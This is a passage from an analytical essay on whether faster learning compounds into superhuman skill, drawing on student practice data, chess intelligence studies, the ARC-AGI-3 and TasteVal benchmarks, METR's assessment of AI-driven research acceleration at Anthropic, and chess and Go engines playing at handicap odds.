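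One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then level off. A straight line fitted to 100 attempts, most of them made after the student has levelled off, is nearly flat for fast and slow learners alike. A few long series can also dominate the data. In one dataset, 16% of the series contained 80% of the attempts. And software that lets students move on once they have mastered a skill collects the fewest attempts from the fastest learners. The replications used the same kind of straight-line model, so they may share the problem.

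This weakens the finding but doesn't reverse it. If the spread were about twice as large, the one-attempt gap would grow to roughly two, which is still far less than the nine-attempt gap that came from initial knowledge.

Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, also objects that the study assumes students learn nothing from the lesson they usually receive before they start practising. A student who learns a lot from the lesson therefore appears to have known the material already. This could hide the differences that matter, because a fast learner might understand an explanation the first time and need hardly any practice.

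The study also counts attempts and ignores how long they take, as an essay from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) points out. It therefore measures learning per observation, so two students who each need seven attempts count as equally fast even if one spends ten minutes on them and the other an hour.

The software may have made the students more alike. In a Carnegie Mellon University article about the research, the team says that all the systems create good conditions for learning, such as immediate feedback. Without such feedback, people in some professions barely improve. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters become experts, while parole officers, court judges and clinical psychologists generally do not. A parole officer may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, and often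 never does. A much better mind in the same job would face the same wait, so the ceiling on skill depends partly on the world.

Human brains share the same basic design, so the practice records of seven thousand students cannot show how fast a mind with a different design could learn. But the similarity in how fast students learn suggests that differences in what people achieve depend a lot on what they already know, which a machine could copy in full from another machine.

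### Intelligence and practice in chess

Chess ratings make it possible to track the same people's skill for decades. A player's Elo rating rises when they win and falls when they lose, and ratings run from about 1,000 for a beginner to about 2,850 for the world's best.

*Playing off the curve* discusses data on players at international level, whose average rating rose from about 2200 to more than 2500 with practice. Their improvement levelled off, as they closed roughly 20% of the remaining distance to their eventual level in each period. The model gives this pattern at φ = 0, but also at any φ below 1 once a learner is close to the ceiling. These players were already very good when the records began, so we can't use their ratings to determine how far knowledge helped them at the start.

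*The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci et al., 2019) tested directly whether more intelligent people gain more from practice. The study followed the ratings of 90 Austrian chess players from 1994 to 2016, measuring practice by the number of tournament games each had played and intelligence by a test. With the same amount of practice, the more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age.

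Hess reports in *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master* that practice alone accounted for 34% of the variation in chess ratings and intelligence alone for 5%. When the researchers allowed the effect of each to depend on the other, the two together accounted for about 47%.

If these results are right, they support the claim that faster learning raises the ceiling. The higher peaks match the model's prediction for a larger a, and the slower decline suggests a smaller δ. The two effects reinforce each other because the ceiling depends on a divided by δ. A player who learned 20% faster and forgot 20% more slowly would have a ceiling 1.5 times as high at φ = 0 and about five times as high at φ = 0.75.

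In *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022), the statistician Bruno Wiesend thinks the results are wrong. The players took the intelligence test only once, in 2003 or 2004, although some kinds of intelligence decline with age. They had volunteered after an offer to learn about their own intelligence, and their scores on the numerical part clustered around two values, 98 and 126, so they were probably not typical players.

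Wiesend's main objection is that the analysis treated about 20 ratings of the same person as if they came from different people. A strong player who enjoys winning may enter more tournaments, and this could look like an effect of practice in the analysis. When Wiesend applied the same method to 90 German players, more games were associated with higher ratings. After he gave each player an individual curve, the number of games made no difference to ratings in adulthood.

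This is a serious problem for the claim about practice. The implications for intelligence are less clear, because the German records contain no intelligence scores, so Wiesend could not test whether that effect would also disappear. The journal that published the study rejected his manuscript without a detailed review. Until someone repeats the analysis on a larger group, with individual curves and repeated intelligence tests, the study is only modest evidence that faster learners peak higher.

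Wiesend also cites an earlier study of 23 elite young players in which intelligence did not predict skill and, if anything, the more intelligent players were slightly less skilled. This is weak evidence against an effect, because a child can get into an elite group through unusual intelligence or unusual dedication, so the less intelligent children in such a group will tend to be more dedicated.

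### Working memory as a cause of faster learning

Some people may learn faster because they can hold more in mind. To learn from a lost chess game, a player has to remember the plan, the move that spoiled it and the alternatives at the same time. A player who loses track of one may draw the wrong lesson or none. A larger working memory then raises learning per observation, so two people can learn different amounts from the same game.

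Studies of skilled people fit this idea. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, and that stronger players tend to have better working memory.

These are correlations, so learning might be sped up by something else that goes along with working memory. One test would be to enlarge people's working memory and see whether they learn faster. Researchers have tried this with training programmes, but *Does Far Transfer Exist?* finds no good evidence that the benefits extend to very different tasks. Perhaps working memory doesn't cause faster learning, or perhaps the training only teaches people tricks for the exercises without increasing their capacity. A machine's designers could test this more cleanly by changing its capacity directly.

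Chess and music lessons also don't make people noticeably better at unrelated subjects. Knowledge may therefore help a great deal with learning more in the same field and hardly at all in a distant one. φ would then be high for learning a second chess opening and close to zero for learning chemistry after chess. If the same is true of machines, compounding could take a machine far beyond people in one field without giving it a similar lead in others.

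## How fast AI models learn, and whether it speeds up AI research

AI models differ from human brains in design, so researchers can use them for a test they couldn't run with students or chess players alone. They can give a model and a person the same unfamiliar task and count how many observations each needs to master it. In 2026 they did this with puzzle games and AI research.

### Games without instructions

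The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built 135 games called ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a player learns. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so outside knowledge helps little. Later levels combine rules the player had to discover in earlier ones. The foundation rejected any level that a player pressing keys at random would win more than once in 10,000 tries.

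The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%, because the ratio of 10% is squared. Only actions that change the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The benchmark therefore measures how much a model learns per observation, not per hour.

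In March 2026 the leading models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, and finishing a level at that point earns 4%. Scores this low therefore mean the models failed to finish most levels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored far higher, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its score depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows the model each position and passes back its moves. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long.

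| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Squaring may make the gaps between these scores exaggerate the differences in play. A model that finished every level with 82% more actions than the baseline would score 30.2%, and one that used 26% more would score 62.7%. Actual scores also reflect levels the model never finished.

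The scoring limits the credit for unusual efficiency, so a score near 100% cannot show how far a model exceeds people. Action counts measure this better. At maximum effort in OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models could win the games.

### How good a comparison the games provide

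The two harnesses differ mostly in memory, which mattered more than extra thinking. People remember more than their notes from one move to the next, so OpenAI's harness is arguably the fairer test.

However, a harness can also give a model the answers. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games and then tried them on other games. One harness raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another, because its designers had supplied a strategy that worked only in some games. OpenAI's harness is less open to this objection because it manages memory and does not suggest how to play.

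Astra also played in a third harness where it could write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' movements. The human players didn't have these tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The human baseline comes from members of the public in San Francisco, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants, who each had one attempt at a game. Across the 25 public games, they finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. ARC Prize says people can solve every game because at least two participants finished each one, though a typical participant could not solve them all.

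The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. Because this leaves out everyone who got stuck, it is a higher standard than the average member of the public, though still much lower than the best human performance. ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best player, but replaced that standard because one lucky choice could decide who had the fewest actions. Astra has therefore learned these games from fewer actions than ordinary successful players, but nobody has shown that it needs fewer than the best puzzle-solvers.

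People also had little reason to use fewer actions. Both they and the models were told only to win, and people earned a bonus for each game they finished. For a person with a limited session, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working out the result beforehand, so some of the human actions may reflect impatience rather than slow learning.

The count is also hard to interpret because it includes the moves needed to win once the player knows the rules. Suppose a level takes at least 20 actions, a typical person uses 50 and a model uses 24. The model uses about half as many actions as the person, but only 4 unnecessary ones compared with the person's 30. The average could therefore greatly understate its advantage in learning. But the model might instead have discovered the rules no sooner than the person and then planned a shorter route.

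The games have fixed rules and no randomness, so every action gives reliable information, as in the search for a broken cable. A player who works out the rules can plan the rest exactly. In a hospital or a market, the same action can have different results on different days, so a learner may need to repeat it many times to find out whether it works. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games do not represent such open-ended problems.

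Despite these limits, the result is evidence against the idea that people learn about as much from each observation as any mind could. Chollet could answer that a factor of two is the kind of modest improvement he allows for. The machine was also more expensive. Its run at maximum effort cost over $17,000 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

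### What the models learned beforehand

A model that learns a new game quickly has already learned a great deal, and that earlier learning was much less efficient. Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, wrote in *Bridging the Data Gap Between Children and Large Language Models* (2023) that language models receive about 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do.

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), or about 11 trillion words. Somebody listening to ordinary speech day and night would need about 140,000 years to hear that many.

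The comparison is somewhat unfair to models, because they also learn law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages from this text. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the winning models trained on at most 100 million words and still did better in the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions. Those tests mainly covered language skills such as grammar, so a large part of the extra text in ordinary training must go towards teaching models about the world. The winners also read the same text many times, which children cannot do with conversation.

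Children also see and touch things, which may help them learn what words mean, but this can't explain the whole difference, since children born blind also learn to speak fluently. Children may also inherit some knowledge, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up tens of thousands of gigabytes. The genome is therefore too small to hold anything like a training set, though evolution could have stored a better way of learning in it.

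Human brains show that a mind can learn language from far less data than current training methods use. This is mixed evidence for the claim that more intelligent minds learn more from each observation. During training, today's models learn far less than people do from the same amount of data, but developers know that large improvements are possible.

Models probably learn new tasks quickly in large part because of slow learning during training. Under Chollet's formula, a model that had practised on millions of similar games would get little credit for learning the next one quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could produce such practice by having a model invent tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the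 benchmark's own numbering of colours, although nobody had mentioned the benchmark or the numbering to it.

To make such practice less useful, the foundation kept 110 of the new games private and gave them rules that overlap little with the public games' rules. Practice could still have taught Astra general habits, such as testing each key once and writing down what it does. Adults have learned similar habits over decades of experience, but from much less text than Astra.

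The paper argued in April 2026 that models can reason well only in fields where they have extensive knowledge, and that highly efficient adaptation to new problems was still "well outside our reach". Part of this claim is now out of date, because Astra adapted efficiently to games its developers had not seen. The paper may still be right about problems that differ more from anything in training.

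Slow learning during training may matter little in practice, because developers pay for training once and can then run many copies of the model. Even an expensive training run may add little to the cost of each task.

However, what a model learns quickly in use does not automatically accumulate. Playing a game does not change the model's parameters. Its discoveries stay in its notes and reasoning, and a copy without them has to start again. Learning compounds only if developers, or the models themselves, carry such discoveries into later tasks or into the training of the next model. This would have the largest effect in AI research.

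### Choosing experiments better than experts

A researcher who learns more from each experiment needs less time and computing power to make the same progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight AI research tasks, including choosing text to train a model and defending a model against hostile prompts.

Each model acted as a researcher. It described an experiment in words, and a separate AI model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. This kept programming skill from affecting the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The models and the humans each had up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, within 120 hours of elapsed time.

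Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt at each task. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, though with only eight tasks the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, reached 0.03. The best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

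This tests learning per observation in a more realistic setting than a puzzle game, and it compares the model with the best of about three specialists instead of a typical member of the public. It still doesn't establish that a model learns faster than the best researcher alive. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary, so higher spending alone doesn't explain the model's advantage.

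Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration, however, when they looked only at how good a model's result was after the full 40 hours and ignored how quickly it made progress. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can hold because progress on a task slows down as computing time increases. Suppose that near the experts' level, every doubling of computing time improves the score by only 5%. A model whose final score is 5% better than the experts' then matches them in half the time, and one whose score is 10% better matches them in a quarter of it, so a small gain in the final score corresponds to a large saving in time. The third step of the argument, from faster learning to better performance, holds here, but performance is improving much more slowly than learning speed.

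Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI model sort 540 of the submissions that models had chosen as their final entries. Some followed existing recipes, some combined published methods and some substantially changed a component. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

The models surpassed the experts here by combining and adjusting known ideas well. None of the experts' final entries contained an invention either, so the result isn't evidence that only people can invent. With forty hours on one chip, there may be little reason to try inventing something.

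The experts remained better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them first repeated a training run to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment.

### Predicting a result without running the experiment

A researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome does not have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs, given the results of previous experiments in the same run.

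In this case the researchers could estimate the irreducible error by repeating 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random choices made in training, and measuring how much the scores varied. The estimated minimum error was 0.21, compared with 0.61 for always predicting the previous score.

Models had closed about half of that gap, which left considerable room for better prediction. If the trend continued, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. The true minimum may be higher than 0.21, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the coding model carried out the same instructions.

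More thinking may also replace some experiments. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5 think much longer while its experiments ran, it began writing down numerical predictions and deciding in advance when to abandon a run. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range included no improvement.

### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal gave every researcher a problem and a quick, accurate score, but much research provides neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts never tried this harder version, which might have slowed them too.

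Other benchmarks test whether models can recognise a promising project before anyone carries it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, while human researchers agreed with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs, most models did not clearly beat that.

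*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions to the researchers but fell far behind them on concrete approaches.

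A machine with better judgement than people could do badly on some of these tests. *TASTE* rewards agreement with human researchers, and *IdeaTaste* rewards predicting what they will do next. An excellent idea that nobody else has had would score poorly on both. Still, the evidence consistently shows that models now run a given investigation better than many experts do, but are less reliable at choosing what to investigate.

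### Faster progress at Anthropic

If AI is speeding up AI research, the labs that build the models should notice first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic, where it examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. It published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

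METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate is based on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

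The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make later progress look faster, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the finding.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. On their own, the models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers told METR they had seen early signs that this might change soon.

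Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR says the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The redactions included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and withholding such details may even be good for safety.

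There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company. It also criticised Anthropic's account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

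That threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

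In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy covers both observed and expected acceleration, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without conceding that METR was right about the current models.

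### Does the acceleration compound?

If research doubles in speed once and then stays at that speed, the speedup is not compounding. A single increase in one year's data could come from either a lasting feedback loop or a one-off improvement.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what the doubling implies. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She attributes models' improvement to more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.

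Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With no additional computing power, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much research work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

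The same formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Making overall progress four times as fast would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times as much research work. That is about five times the work needed to make progress twice as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find.

Limited computing power slows progress less if models also become better at choosing experiments. In the formula, learning twice as much from each experiment is equivalent to having twice the computing power. Doubling both the amount of research work and the quality of the experiments would therefore double the rate of progress, whereas doubling the amount of work alone would raise it by 41%. This is why TasteVal's rapid doubling matters to forecasts.

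Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, AI progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises effective research effort by about 17%. Cunningham's team had estimated about 9%, below that threshold. TasteVal's trend adds a separate effect, equivalent to about 16% more experimental computing power per point. With that included, progress sustains itself for most of the values that Cunningham's team consider plausible.

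But the result assumes a lab where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The result also assumes that progress on small, easily scored tasks carries over to the largest training runs. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

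The estimates of how much work AI adds are uncertain too. A laboratory's code output can grow much faster than its research output. Thomas Kwa of METR analysed Anthropic's report that its code output had risen eightfold, and found the rise compatible with researchers being about 2.75 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with his analysis. If 2.75 were right, overall progress under Cotra's model would be only about 1.3 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's range. But Kwa's figure is for spring 2026, and the models had improved by October.

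Cotra and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz both think the acceleration could soon become much greater. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) Because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked for them or how soon one might appear.

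These results suggest that AI progress speeds up further AI progress to some extent. METR finds faster progress and attributes most of it to AI, and TasteVal identifies a skill that better models could use to speed up the development of their successors. Neither shows that this feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself without growing amounts of computing power and human work.

### What slows research down

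In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested asking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much a task would benefit from more intelligence, given everything else the task requires. More intelligence may help less when the work depends on how fast cells or animals grow, when people refuse to cooperate, or when the data doesn't exist. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test, so Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

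Slow experiments limit the gains from faster thinking much more than the gains from better judgement. Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and six to test. A mind that thought infinitely fast would reduce the ten years to six, so research would go only 1.7 times as fast. A mind that chose better drugs could do more. If one candidate in four succeeds and researchers test them one after another, each success takes 24 years of trials on average. If better judgement raised the success rate to one in two, each success would take 12 years.

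Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by inventing better experiments. He predicted that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That would be roughly a tenfold speedup, which is still far smaller than a model's advantage over humans in thinking speed.

AI research also has slow experiments. Training a full-sized model can take months, and a laboratory can't learn how the model turned out until it has finished. Researchers save time by testing ideas on small models first, but some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. More copies of an AI can run more small tests at once if there are enough chips, but they can't shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the last. TasteVal studied this kind of sequence, with one experiment at a time, and found that a better researcher reached the same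 point in fewer steps.

Tasks without quick feedback are another obstacle. In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects come. The contrast between TasteVal and the tests of choosing problems fits the gap they describe. The gap also fits how developers train reasoning models, by rewarding answers that a computer can check. If developers found a good way to score open-ended work, the gap could close.

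Commercial software shows that a large gain in one activity can produce only a small gain overall. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, make sure it works and persuade people to use it.

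The comparison with AI laboratories is imperfect because a laboratory can use an improved training method without waiting for customers to download it, and can often test the method within hours. AI research is therefore slowed less than most fields, so gains may compound there while progress elsewhere is delayed. A laboratory could train several generations of models during one six-year drug trial. The newest model might then design a much better drug, but testing it would take another six years.

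## Chess and Go: how far above humans machines play, and why

Chess and Go have exact rules, so every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly. Nobody can calculate that result for the start of either game, because there are too many ways to continue. But computer programs now play both games far better than people, which lets us estimate how much room there is above the best human play. Researchers have also published how some of these programs learned, and what happened when people tried to learn from them.

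### Ratings and handicaps

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the stronger player is D points ahead, that player's expected share of the points is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 rating points predicts a score of about 91%. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reports that no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. That gap predicts that the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Testers can only measure such a high rating through games between programs, because people lose almost every time.

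A rating measures how reliably one player beats another, not how close either is to perfect play. In August 2026, Scott Alexander pointed out in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that if the best people played 99% as well as possible and machines 99.9%, the machines might still win every game.

Ratings can also understate an improvement. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note that frequent draws narrow the gaps between chess ratings. Their program AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, played 100 games against the champion engine Stockfish. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which equals a lead of only about 100 points under the rating formula.

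A handicap is a more concrete measure of the gap. The stronger side starts without a pawn or a piece, and the handicap that makes the match even shows how much of that advantage the weaker side loses through mistakes. Alexander writes that when a machine first beat the world champion, in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead. The figure has since grown to about 2.4 pawns. It is growing a little more slowly toward the third pawn than it did over the first two, but Alexander sees no clear plateau, and uses the figure to estimate how much room prediction has to improve.

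### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

The best check on that figure comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's ideas. Versions of it play with pieces missing on the website Lichess, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on home computers. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), he estimates that a missing knight is worth about three pawns, a missing rook about four and a missing queen about eight.

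In the Jerusalem tournament, each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela started most games without a rook, against players rated from 1900 to 2463. It won 18 of these games, drew 8 and lost 5. Kaufman concludes that in slow games, Leela is evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and with one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight.

On these estimates, each pawn of handicap is worth about 200 rating points. A handicap of 2.4 pawns would suit a player rated about 2720, and the world's best, at about 2850, would need only about 1.75 pawns. Alexander's figure is therefore reasonable for slow games against elite grandmasters, though perhaps high for the very best. Evidence on knight odds is limited. Only two of the Jerusalem games used them. In a slow match at knight odds in January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led Leela 4–3 with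 one game left (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

Leela can give away much more material in faster games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over a series of games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong succeeded, after a losing first day.

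| Leela's handicap | Rough size in pawns | Time for each human player | Opponent | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | 3 | blitz (a few minutes) | Nakamura | won 14–2 |
| Rook | 4 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen for knight | 5 | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Xiong | lost 14–20 |

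Kaufman found that Leela, giving rook odds, performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but 2321 in slow chess. Leela moved quickly in both, so most of the difference must come from people playing better when they have time to think. The slow result may understate what the engine can do, because Leela was playing up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card.

Alexander mentions that the AI model Fable was convinced no engine could ever win a queen down, and guessed that even perfect play could overcome a handicap of only three to five pawns. The first claim looks wrong for fast games. Nakamura had an extra queen and only drew a match against an engine at bullet chess, the fastest common form. Kaufman reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that, at three minutes plus two seconds a move, players needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2767 to break even against Leela when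 it played White without its queen. No result in slow chess comes close to this.

### What a handicap measures

A player who starts a knight ahead should win with correct play, so Leela can save the game only if the opponent makes mistakes. In Jerusalem, no one beat Leela at rook odds with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Leela kept the position complicated until the opponent made one serious error that made the game close, and then usually won through the opponent's smaller errors.

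An engine that expects perfect replies plays odds games badly, because it has no reason to prefer one losing move to another. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the project began when a member of the Leela team suggested a setting called *contempt*, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. The team later trained a separate network for odds games. Before that, the best result against grandmasters at knight odds and a similar speed was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, by another engine. The new network then beat Lenderman 14 games to 2.

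Much of that jump probably came from the network setting people harder problems, which the team had trained it to do. The size of the handicap therefore reflects both how far human moves are from the best ones and how well the machine exploits human weaknesses. Further growth in the handicap would show that a machine can gain a larger advantage over people than correct play alone would give it, and that total advantage is what matters to a person playing against it. It would not by itself prove that people play chess less correctly than we thought.

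Engines still fall short of perfect play. The Spectator describes a game in which Stockfish evaluated a position as a virtually certain win for White, while Leela had already found a defence.

### Twelve thousand years of games

AlphaZero began with the rules of chess and random moves. Given a position, its neural network estimated the final result and a probability for each move. Before each training move, the program simulated 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rated highly and that the search had not yet explored much. This search usually found a better move than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's move choices and the result of the game. The improved network made the next search better, so the learning compounded.

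AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips. A professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500. AlphaZero played about 240 times as many, which would take a person 12,000 years at that rate. It overtook Stockfish, a chess program already stronger than any human, after four hours, so it needed fewer than half of these games to surpass people.

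AlphaZero learned extremely quickly, but it needed far more games than people do. People become grandmasters within a small part of one career. They also study other people's games, which complicates the comparison, but even that shared record is small next to AlphaZero's training. Beheim's database of professional Go contains 118,348 usable games from four centuries, while AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours.

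Narayanan and Kapoor are partly right that machines win at chess largely because of speed. Speed explains much of their training but much less of their play. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, because its network picked out the moves worth examining. The evidence from Go is even clearer. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, becomes superhuman at 64 search steps per move. A person could look at that many positions in a few minutes, but would not judge them as well.

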